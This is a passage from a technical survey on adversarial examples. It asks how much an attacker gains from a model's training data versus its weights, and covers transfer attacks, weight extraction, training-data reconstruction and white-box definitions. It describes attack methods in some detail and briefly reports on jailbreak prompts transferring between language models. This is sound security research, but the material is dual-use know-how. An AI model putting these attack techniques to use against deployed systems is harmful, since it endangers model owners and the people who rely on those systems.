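One defense left little difference between an attacker who has the weights and one who has only the training data. It runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects an input if the answers vary too much. Even an attacker with the weights doesn't know which units will be off, so the adversarial example has to work for many versions of the network. Such an example needs little extra distance to fool a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. On MNIST, the attack with the weights took an average distance of 3.68. The resulting examples also fooled a model trained on different data 90%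 of the time, and increasing the distance by another 15% raised this to 98%.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. Their scheme treats knowledge of the training data as a separate item, as does an earlier scheme called FTC (features, training set and classifier). They attacked an MNIST classifier by changing the pixels that most raised the score of a chosen label, and made 100 attempts under each condition.

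| What the attacker had | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | 80% | 80% |
| 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the training images and some others, 45,000 in all | 90% | 18% |
| 80% of the training images and more others, 50,000 in all | 96% | 19% |
| A surrogate with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| A surrogate with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |

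Lacking the target's weights explains the sharp fall in success rate in Suciu and colleagues' figures better than lacking some of its training images does, although they attribute the fall to the missing images. The only attacker who did well had the weights, and among those without them, having 80% of the training images instead of 70% made almost no difference. The comparison doesn't include an attacker who trained the right architecture on all 50,000 images, which would show how much the missing images mattered.

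The high success rates on the attackers' own models suggest that the attacks may also have failed because the changes were too small. These attackers were like the spammer who stops at ε = 0.11, when the surrogate has changed its answer but the target hasn't.

Not knowing the features reduced the attacker's success even more. When the attacker could not see the edges of any image and had to train and attack on cropped versions, success on the target fell to between 3% and 7%.

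The same paper compares exact and similar data in equal amounts, though for poisoning. The attacker wanted Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, to miss one particular app. The attack worked 27% of the time with 8,514 apps from Drebin's own training set and 21% of the time with 8,514 other apps from the same distribution. The difference is fairly small, even though a poisoner has more reason to want the exact data than someone crafting adversarial examples.

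### Attacks with very little data or none

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need most of its training data. The attack by Papernot and colleagues discussed earlier started with only about ten images of each digit. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs also learns the target's mistakes, whereas the original training labels contain only the answers the developers intended.

Suciu and colleagues give a similar explanation for earlier work in which the same attack on digits transferred more than 80% of the time. The attacker in that work had expanded the training set deliberately instead of sampling at random, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. The choice of additional data had a larger effect than having 80% of the original set instead of 70% did in Suciu and colleagues' own tests.

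Surrogates and queries also work well together. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that use a surrogate to find a promising starting point and then refine it by querying the target. Other attacks they describe use the target's answers to improve the surrogate. In one case, they added surrogate models to an older query attack, and it then did better than a newer attack whose paper had reported beating it.

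Some attackers need neither queries nor training data, because someone else has already trained a suitable surrogate. For example, an attacker who downloads a trained image classifier needs only the image they want to alter. Suya and colleagues treat access to such models as separate from access to data.

The 2026 attack by Nie and colleagues, discussed earlier, is the strongest recent result of this kind. It fooled GPT-5.4 about three times in four. In older experiments on digits and small photographs, success without the weights often depended on a closely matched surrogate, but those experiments are a poor guide to how well transfer works against models like GPT-5.4. The attackers didn't have GPT-5.4's training data, so their result doesn't show how much that data would have helped.

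The full training set of a leading commercial model would also be hard to use, because training a comparable surrogate on it would take enormous computing resources. Most attackers would probably get further with the public models they already have. A digit classifier, by contrast, takes minutes to train on an ordinary computer, so anyone with the MNIST images can make as many surrogates as they like.

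## What do published attacks show when ranked by what the attacker knew?

Published attacks seem to show that training data adds little for an attacker who has the target's weights, but matters a great deal for one who relies on a surrogate model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) reached both conclusions in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* by grouping recent attacks on image classifiers by the knowledge each used and comparing success rates. The first conclusion holds, although one of the main figures behind it is a mistake. Training data probably does help attackers who rely on a surrogate, but the comparison can't show how much the exact training data matters.

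### Four categories of knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide what an attacker might know into four categories.

| Category | What the attacker might have |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, or the model's scores or labels for chosen inputs |
| Data | The training data, other samples from the same distribution, or data from elsewhere |
| Training | The whole training algorithm, or facts about it such as the loss function |
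| Defense | The defense with its settings, the defense without them, or a list of possible defenses |

Within a category, one item ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Weights rank above scores, because anyone with the weights can run the model. Scores rank above labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. An attacker can't compute scores from labels, since two models may give an input the same label but different scores. An attacker also can't always recover the weights from the architecture and the scores, because many sets of weights may fit any finite set of scores.

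None of the three kinds of data ranks above another, because an attacker can't compute one from another. An attacker ranks higher only by having a combination of them. For example, an attacker with the training data and some unrelated images ranks above one with the training data alone.

Weights and training data are in different categories because developers use the data and generate the weights. The ranking rule also gives a reason to separate them, since an attacker can't compute either from the other alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use "white-box" only for the weights, which matches MITRE's usage but not NIST's general definition.

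### Knowledge granted and knowledge used

Fenaux and Kerschbaum demonstrate the framework on the attacks by Mądry and colleagues. For the white-box PGD attack, they list the weights and the loss function but leave the data entry empty. Mądry and colleagues had the training data, since they trained the network themselves, but PGD doesn't use it. For the transfer attacks in the same paper, Fenaux and Kerschbaum list the training data and the whole training algorithm, because training the surrogates required both.

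The framework therefore records what an attack uses, whereas NIST's definition concerns what a threat model grants the attacker. An empty data entry doesn't mean the attacker lacked the data, and the success rate of such an attack can't show whether a different attack could have used the data effectively. Testing that requires comparing attacks that use the data with attacks that don't.

### How they compared the attacks

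Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and kept 20 for "quality and relevance". The success rates come from only nine of these, which they split into 15 variants by the knowledge used. None of the 83 papers used information about a defense, so the results don't cover that category.

They took every figure from the original papers and ran no attacks themselves. Where a paper didn't report the target's accuracy on unaltered images, they used a figure from another paper that had attacked the same architecture. They needed this accuracy because a success rate can include images the model already got wrong. Their alternative score is the square of the error rate under attack minus the square of the ordinary error rate. An attack that raises the error rate from 24% to 97% scores 0.97² − 0.24² = 0.88.

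The table gives the average success rates the papers report for undefended models. "Similar data" means other samples from the training distribution. Where a cell has several figures, each is for a different attack.

| What the attack uses, according to Fenaux and Kerschbaum | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 97.8% | |
| Weights and similar data | 98.6% | 99.96% |
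| Weights and no data | 97.1%, 100% | |
| Answers to queries and no data | 98.5%, 99.5% | 100% |
| Surrogate and training data | 72.4%, 79.7%, 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Surrogate and similar data | | 87.0% |
| Surrogate and other data only | | 47.2% |

They conclude that data makes little difference to an attacker who has the weights but is crucial for transfer attacks. They add that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, since the best one on CIFAR-10 came within 7.3 percentage points of the best attack that used the weights. The query attacks in the table used no data and succeeded almost every time, so data seems crucial only when the attacker has neither the weights nor a way to query the target.

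Published attacks are hard to rank by what the attacker knew because researchers design their experiments differently. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) write in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that published attacks rest on disparate assumptions and that their definitions of the best attack can't be compared. Suya and colleagues also found that papers on black-box attacks differ in the kinds of knowledge they assume the attacker has.

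Fenaux and Kerschbaum's paper also contains some errors. It appeared in February 2024, a month after Fenaux's master's thesis, *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, which presents the same framework. The paper's submission record showed no revised version as of November 2025.

### Checking the result for attackers with the weights

The 97.1% figure comes from a transfer attack that used the training data, not from an attack with the weights and no data. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained surrogate and trains it for ten more passes through the training data, with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights changing. It saves 40 versions along the way and uses a different one at each step of the attack, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on any single surrogate.

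The 97.1% was measured on a ResNet-50, an image classifier with the same architecture as the surrogate but trained separately by other developers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum may have mistaken the two for the same model. Adversarial examples made with a single ordinary surrogate fooled this target 45.3% of the time. Using the 40 versions raised this to 95.4%, and adding momentum, which combines gradients from earlier steps, raised it to 97.1%. The attacker had the training data and the right architecture but not the target's weights, so the result is evidence of how well transfer can work. The same attack with momentum fooled Inception v3, which has a different architecture, only 27.4% of the time.

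Without this figure, the only ImageNet result for an attacker with the weights but no data is the 100% from an attack on three vision transformers. The 97.8% for an attacker with both the weights and the training data comes from two convolutional networks, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which reported the 97.8%, also contains a better comparison. Its attack uses a second network, called a generator, trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet training images. The generator learns to alter each image so that one of the target's intermediate layers responds as differently as possible to it than to the original. After training, the generator can alter a new image in a single pass, without calculating gradients.

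Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with several others on the same models and test images. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the error rates of two networks when the attacker has their weights.

| Attack with the target's weights | Uses training data? | VGG-16 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.9% | 24.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | No | 97.5% | 95.0% |
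| Iterative attack on intermediate layers, 100 steps | No | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' generator | Yes | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| An earlier generator | Yes | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The best attack with training data did less than one percentage point better than the best attack without it. These undefended networks left little room for improvement, so training data could still give a larger benefit on models that are harder to fool.

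In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's figures for defended models, the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the data. They compare two attacks on the same 12 defended CIFAR-10 models, both using the models' weights. A³, which also uses similar data, had an average success rate of 42.1%, while ACG, which uses no data, averaged 41.7%. A third attack used the weights and similar data, as A³ did, but its success rate on one of these models was only 21.3%, compared with 47.0% for A³.

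These comparisons fit the argument that the weights already determine which inputs fool a model. They support Fenaux and Kerschbaum's conclusion better than the 97.1% figure does.

### Checking the result for transfer attacks

All the ImageNet transfer attacks in the survey use surrogates trained on the target's training data, but their success rates vary widely. Zhang and colleagues' generator, which could change each pixel value by up to 10, had a success rate of 93.5%. Gubri and colleagues' attack, with a limit of 4, had a success rate of 72.4%. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum say Gubri and colleagues' paper doesn't specify this limit, but its appendix does.) Another attack, which could change up to 1,024 pixels by any amount, had a success rate of 79.7%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge the comparison is uneven and suspect the differences come from the algorithms and the limits.

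The surrogate's architecture also matters. The 93.5% is an average over five targets, with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. For each target, Fenaux and Kerschbaum used whichever version of the generator had done best. The average drops to 80.6% with VGG-16 as the surrogate and the same method of selection, and to 60.2% with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate but PGD as the attack. An attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know in advance which combination to choose.

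Another transfer attack in the survey had a success rate of only 19.1%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list it in one table as using other data and in another as using training data and similar data, so it is unclear whether this result supports their conclusion or counts against it.

The main evidence that transfer attacks need the training data is the difference between 92.6% and 47.2% on CIFAR-10. The 92.6% comes from Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*. They train a generator and a classifier against each other:

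maximize over g ( minimum over f of the average of L(f(g(x, y)), y) )

The generator alters images to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. Because both keep improving, the generator learns changes that work on more than a single fixed surrogate. In the experiments behind the 92.6% figure, the attackers had the target's training data but not its architecture.

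The 47.2% comes from a generator that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs to attack an ImageNet model, then used on a CIFAR-10 classifier. This attacker had no CIFAR-10 training data, no similar data and no model trained for the same task. The ImageNet surrogate sorted images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories, while the target sorted images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten. The two attacks also differed in algorithm and target. The less successful attack had the larger perturbation budget, 10 compared with about 8, so the budget can't explain its lower success rate.

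Zhang and colleagues' other experiments show that an attacker can sometimes do much better with unrelated data. They used generators trained on ImageNet to attack nine classifiers that identify bird species, car models or aircraft types. The most successful generator reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 90.9% to 20.8%, an error rate of 79.2%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared attacks only on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they didn't include these results. Developers often build specialized classifiers by training an ImageNet network further. If these nine were built that way, they had more in common with the surrogate than one would expect from their training sets.

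To measure the value of the exact training data, one should compare it with similar data while keeping everything else the same. Bose and colleagues come closer to this than the survey does. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in one experiment and on the same data in another. The table gives success rates when the surrogate and the target were both ResNet-18 networks.

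| Attack | Similar data | Same training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues' generator | 87.0% | 97.1% |
| Varied inputs | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Favoring gradients through skip connections | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| Momentum | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| Shifted inputs | 9.1% | 26.5% |

All five attacks did 6 to 19 percentage points better with the same training data. But the models in the first experiment were trained on only 10,000 images each, and those in the second probably had more, so some of the improvement may come from the size of the training sets. The result agrees with the controlled experiments on surrogates, where having the exact training set helped but similar data was often enough.

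### Transfer attacks on defended models

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's results for defended CIFAR-10 models, a transfer attack with training data seems able to match attacks that have the weights. Bose and colleagues' transfer attack has an average success rate of 42.5%, compared with 42.1% for A³ and 41.7% for ACG. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give the first average as 47.5%, but this is an arithmetic error, since the five results (52.2%, 49.9%, 41.4%, 47.5% and 21.6%) average 42.5%.

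Even with the correct average, the comparison is misleading because none of these five models is among the 12 that A³ and ACG attacked. Four of the five had ensemble adversarial training, which protects mainly against transfer attacks. An attack that used the models' weights might therefore have done much better than 42.5% on them.

The fifth was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, on which the transfer attack had a success rate of only 21.6%. The model already misclassified 12.9% of the unaltered images, so the attack added less than nine percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' 20-step PGD attack, which used the weights and nearly the same budget, caused an error rate of about 54% on what appears to be the same network.

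Bose and colleagues used surrogates without adversarial training, which may explain part of this difference. Most of the transfer attacks in the survey relied on the developers' training algorithm, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum complain that researchers rarely say so in their papers.

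## Can a defender count on keeping the training data secret?

A defender usually can't count on keeping the training data secret. The data may already be public, an attacker can often use similar data instead, and developers can't quickly replace a training set that leaks. Researchers have also rebuilt training images from a model's weights, though mostly from small networks with little training data. When testing a defense, it therefore makes sense to assume that the attacker has the data, but this doesn't mean that a white-box attack needs it.

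### Kerckhoffs' principle

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of computer security that dates from 1883, is to assume that the attacker knows how a system works. A cipher, for example, should protect a message even if everything except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to defenses against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defense's algorithm to stay secret, even from a black-box attacker. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it passes two tests:

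1. The secret must be easy to replace. If it leaks, an efficient algorithm must be able to generate a new one.
2. The secret must be impossible to extract. An attacker who queries the system must not be able to learn anything about it.

Random numbers that a defense draws anew for every input pass both tests. A fixed set of random numbers that the developers add to the model's scores fails the second, because an attacker can find the numbers by subtraction. If the attacker expects scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for an ordinary input and receives 1.2 and −0.3, the secret numbers are 0.3 and −0.4.

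Carlini and colleagues don't apply the two tests to training data, but it meets neither well. After a leak, the developers would have to collect and label new examples and train the model again. A hospital with the only scans of a rare disease couldn't do this. Even if new data were available, it would come from much the same distribution as the old data, so an attacker could still train useful surrogates on the leaked set.

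The second test is very strict, because almost any useful classifier reveals something about its training data, if only the categories. Membership inference can reveal more. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a blind guess about whether an example was in the training set is right half the time, so an attacker who does better has learned something about that set.

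Weights don't clearly pass either test. Developers can get new weights by training again with a different random seed, but this takes a lot of computing for a large model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions language models with 7 billion weights that each took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor.

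The new weights would also share many of the old weaknesses, whereas changing an encryption key makes the old key useless for reading new messages. Chang and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model answer requests it should refuse. The 10% of their prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained on the same data with a different random seed.

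Attackers can extract the weights of some small networks through queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues did this in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) for networks with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. If the attacker moves an input steadily in one direction, the model's score changes slope wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker can work out that unit's weights from the change in slope, except for their overall sign, which takes a separate step. The attack needs raw scores to 64-bit precision, so rounding them would hinder it.

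*Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) describes recovering digit classifiers that have up to 100 times as many weights as training examples. These networks are tiny compared with commercial models. A company can guard its model file and limit queries, but it can't control copies of a public dataset.

### What the weights reveal about the training data

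A very simple model's weights can't reveal its exact training data. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same line, f(x) = x, so nobody can tell from the line which points the developer used. Wynne shows more generally that which features of the data an attacker can recover depends on the features the model uses.

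A neural network can have more weights than its training set has pixel values, which gives an attacker much more to work with. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, rebuilt training images from the weights of classifiers with two labels. They relied on a theorem about certain networks that have trained for a very long time. Up to an overall scale, the weights approach a solution of this equation:

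θ = sum over i of λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the network's score for an input, xᵢ is a training image, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The gradient ∇Φ measures how the score changes with each weight. The numbers λᵢ are zero except for the images closest to the boundary between the two labels, so only those images contribute to the weights, as in a support vector machine.

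The attacker knows θ and Φ but not the images or the λᵢ. They start with random images and random λᵢ, calculate the right-hand side, and adjust both until the result matches the weights as closely as possible. The attack also penalizes negative λᵢ and pixel values outside the permitted range.

A rough count of equations and unknowns helps explain why this can work. Haim and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10 photographs had about 4.1 million weights, and the formula gives one equation for each. Its 500 training images had 3,072 values each, so there were only about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, there would be about 154 million unknowns, far more than the number of equations.

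The attack recovered dozens of recognizable, slightly noisy images from a network that told animals from vehicles, and from another that told odd digits from even ones. The conditions were favorable:

- Both networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer received input from every unit in the layer before. Convolutional networks proved more difficult.
- Each network had only 500 training images and labeled all of them correctly. Reconstruction became harder as the number of images grew.
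- Training went through the data a million times.
- The first layer's weights started very close to zero, which made the reconstructions much better.

Haim and colleagues also picked out their best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They had about 100,000 candidate images to choose from for each network, produced by running the attack 100 times. An attacker would need another way to identify the good ones.

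*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the equation has infinitely many other solutions. For example, an attacker could replace an image x with x + v and x − v, and give each half of x's λ. If all three images activate the same units in a two-layer network, the contributions of v cancel and the sum stays the same. When the training images don't vary in every direction, some of these false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the real data.

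An attacker therefore needs some prior knowledge of the data, and in Refael and colleagues' experiments reconstructions got worse as that knowledge got weaker. This gives the developer of an image classifier limited protection, because every attacker knows the range of pixel values. Haim and colleagues found that long training improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues argue that it makes networks less vulnerable. The difference may come from how much the attacker knows, since Refael and colleagues' theory leaves out prior knowledge.

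Other researchers have since loosened the conditions. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo et al., 2023) extended the method to models with more than two labels and to other loss functions. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada et al., 2025) found that, in networks where training changes only the last layer, the whole training set becomes recoverable when the number of weights is much larger than the number of examples times the number of values in each example. The paper's method also worked on deep residual networks, a common type of image classifier.

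By that rule, recovering all of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at the usual size would take a network with far more than 190 billion weights. Large ImageNet classifiers have a few hundred million. The requirement may be lower for data with a simple structure. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, prove that if the examples vary in only r independent directions, the network size needed depends on r instead of the number of pixels. Their attack compares the trained weights with the initial weights, which developers of a new model rarely publish.

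*ImpMIA* (2025) notes that attacks in Haim and colleagues' line of work had reached only a few thousand training examples, mostly with simple networks. It uses the same equation for membership inference instead of reconstruction. The attacker starts with a pool of candidate examples and looks for those that fit the equation best, which is easier than building images from scratch.

An attacker can look for text that has the same effect on a language model as its training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for fine-tuned models, which are base models trained further on a smaller dataset. The attacker has the weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each passage in a large public collection, they calculate how training on it would move the base model's weights. They then choose a set of passages that would together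 move the weights in the direction that fine-tuning did.

In one test, the target model sorted news stories into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 passages that the method chose from Wikipedia was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The chosen passages weren't copies of the real data. In another test, with a Llama model, training on the chosen passages brought a new model most of the way to the performance of one trained on the real data, although by the researchers' measure of distance those passages were hardly closer to the real data than random ones were (1.329 compared with 1.331).

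Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, recover less detailed information, the share of each kind of text in the fine-tuning data. For the language model BERT, their estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. For GPT-2, the average error was 10.4 points.

All these reconstruction methods require the model's weights, and an attacker who has the weights rarely needs the training data to craft adversarial examples. The data would most help an attacker who has to train a surrogate model, but that attacker doesn't have the weights needed to reconstruct it. So although reconstruction is a serious threat to privacy, it adds little to the danger from adversarial examples.

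### From the data back to the weights

Someone who has the training data, the architecture and all the settings can try to get the weights by retraining the model. In the training function h ← train(H, X, Y, r), they lack only the randomness, r. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much lacking r matters by repeatedly training a classifier on the same labeled pictures of clothing. The table shows how often the resulting models agreed on an input's label.

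| Inputs | Different random seeds | Same random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random inputs | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Retraining produced a good copy of the model for ordinary images but a much less reliable one for adversarial examples. Even the same seeds didn't produce the same model, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding after each step means the order can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000.

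These tiny differences build up during training. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small network that produced 1,000 different sets of weights, and random seeds did not cause the variation.

The same thing happens with language models. Chang and colleagues repeated one training run with the same data, seed and starting weights, and compared how often each jailbreak prompt worked on the original and new models. The correlation was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Models built from a single training run had a correlation of 0.985. An attacker who knew the data and the seed would still have trained a noticeably different model.

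Developers can remove this obstacle by making the arithmetic exact or fixing its order. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers published the training data and code. Anyone can use them to repeat the entire training run bit for bit on several kinds of hardware and get the exact weights. The method made the main calculations several times slower. *CertiSum* (2026) achieves identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors and is often faster than ordinary training at a common, higher precision.

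If exact retraining becomes common, an attacker who has the data and the training recipe may need only the seed to reproduce the weights. A long random seed would be hard to guess, but developers couldn't change it without retraining the model. Many seeds are not random. Jagielski and colleagues used 0 for their original model, which is probably the first number an attacker would try.

### If the data is public and the weights are not

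In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) study whether a defender should reveal that a model has a defense, and they assume that an attacker can get the training data. They consider transfer attacks the most realistic kind because companies guard their weights closely and can limit queries, whereas training data typically comes from public sources.

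They treat this as a game. The defender deploys a defended or undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. The attacker wants to raise the target's error rate, and the defender wants to lower it. In one version they choose at the same time, and in the other the defender announces a choice before the attacker responds. The cost of transparency is the difference between the target's error rates in the two versions.

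Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks using 181 published models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, the attacks raised the error rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points with undefended surrogates and 9.0 with a defended surrogate of medium strength. On undefended targets, the average increase was 71.4 points with the undefended surrogates and 20.9 with the defended one.

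The table gives the error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended target, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who says nothing can do slightly better by choosing at random and deploying the undefended model with a probability q that makes both surrogates equally good:

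58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.2153 and an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Transparency therefore costs 0.34 percentage points.

Even this disadvantage arises only because the defender has to announce which of the two models was chosen. The defender could publish the probability of choosing each model and keep the actual choice secret, and the error rate would still be 36.07%. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since a random choice is easy to replace with a new one.

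Across nine attacks and two datasets, transparency raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, transparency did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet. These effects are small. A defender would also care that the defended ImageNet models misclassified 28.3% of unaltered images, compared with 24.2% for the undefended ones.

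The experiments can't show what a defender gains by hiding the training data, because every attacker had surrogates trained on the same public datasets as the targets. Security companies, however, have private malware collections. Keeping these secret may help the companies somewhat, but attackers can collect other malware.

### The case against requiring the data

Defining white-box attacks as requiring the training data can make an attack look less practical than it is. Suppose researchers use a malware detector's weights to get altered malware past it, and call their attack white-box. A security team that follows NIST's general definition might conclude that a real attacker would also need the company's private malware collection, and so guard the collection carefully but worry less about the model file, which is all the attack uses.

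The definition also doesn't distinguish which information made an attack succeed. One white-box attack might use only a neural network's weights, while another might use the examples that a nearest-neighbor defense stores. A defender would need to protect the weights against the first attack and the stored examples against the second. If both papers report only that the attacker had full knowledge, the defender can't tell which information to protect.

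### Different rules for defenses and attacks

A possible solution is to test defenses against an attacker who has the weights, the training data and the training algorithm, and for attack papers to state the least information their attacks need. A defense paper claims that no attack within its threat model works. If that is true for an attacker with all three, it is also true for an attacker with only some of them. An attack paper claims that a particular attack works, and an attack that works with the weights alone also works for someone who has the data as well.

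Carlini and colleagues support much of this. They want defenses tested against an attacker who adapts to the defense and takes as long as necessary to look for the best attack. They also say that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. If a defense paper assumes that the attacker lacks the training data, an attack that uses the data may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the paper's claim. An attack that uses only the weights refutes a claim of white-box robustness under either definition.

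The proposal is sound, but assuming that the attacker has the training data can affect the result only if the evaluation uses the data, for example to train surrogates or to attack a part of the defense that compares inputs with training examples. "Everything" should also exclude secrets that pass both of Carlini and colleagues' tests, such as fresh random numbers.

Some defenses are only meant to stop realistic attackers. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam detector whose attackers can't see the model should be evaluated differently from a self-driving car's vision system. A defense that fails against an attacker who knows everything about it might still block most spam. Its developers could report results against both kinds of attacker and explain why they expect real ones to know less.

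It is hard to establish the least information an attack needs. An attack that works without the training data doesn't need it, but when an attack fails without the data, a better algorithm might still succeed, as happened with universal perturbations. Authors can at least state everything their attack used, including any data used to choose its settings, and test how much the success rate falls without each item. For a transfer attack, they should say whether the surrogate was trained on the target's own training examples or only on similar ones.

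## What if a model's weights are public but its training data is not?

Someone who downloads an open-weight language model can calculate its gradients but usually can't see its training data. Researchers who attack such models with adversarial prompts generally call the attacks white-box. Under a definition that requires access to the training data, most of these attacks would be gray-box, although the search for a prompt uses only the weights.

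### What developers release

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the training function h ← train(H, X, Y, r), X is a stretch of text and Y is the token that follows it, so most of the training data is ordinary text. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes releasing training data and training code alongside the weights as uncommon.

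OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, from which OpenAI filtered harmful content. Nobody can tell from this description whether a particular web page was in the training set. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which introduces two models from the company DeepSeek, links to the weights but describes the data only as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality tokens".

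Fully open models, whose training data is also public, are the exception. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 379 billion weights. The developers published the final weights, 380 versions saved during training, the training logs, the code and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The release of *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, also includes every data point used to build the models.

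Even with a fully open model, it can be hard to say what the exact training data is. For the later stages of K2-Horizon's training, the developers provide programs that can regenerate the data. If those programs use a language model to write examples, a second run may produce different text, so an attacker would have similar but not identical data. The largest K2-Horizon model was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for the result, and changes to make successful behavior more likely. A definition that requires the training data would need to specify whether this means the tasks, the attempts, the scores or all three.

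The table shows how an attacker who has downloaded everything public would be labeled under MITRE's definition, which leaves out the training data, and NIST's general definition, which includes it. NIST wrote its three labels for predictive AI, so applying them to language models extends their original use.

| Model | What is public about the data | MITRE | NIST, general definition |
|---|---|---|---|
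| gpt-oss-120b | A general description | White-box | Gray-box |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The amount and a few words of description | White-box | Gray-box |
| Olmo 3 | The data | White-box | White-box |
| K2-Horizon | The data, with programs to regenerate some of it | White-box | White-box, if regenerated data counts |

An attacker could run the same program on gpt-oss-20b and Olmo 3 and use the same kinds of information in both attacks. The two attacks would still have different labels under NIST's general definition.

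### The Open Source AI Definition

A similar dispute over training data arose in defining "open source" AI. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in 2024. Developers who want to use the term must release the weights, the complete training code and "data information", which must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

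Data information includes a complete description of all the training data, including its origin and how the developers selected, labeled and filtered it. Developers must also list which data is public and which others can obtain, including for a fee, and where to get each. They don't have to release data that they can't legally share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical records, whose description a hospital could use to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

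In adversarial-attack terms, a substantially equivalent system is a surrogate. The definition therefore guarantees an attacker the weights and enough information to build a surrogate, but not X and Y. Someone who attacks an open-source medical model trained on private records would still be a gray-box attacker in NIST's general sense.

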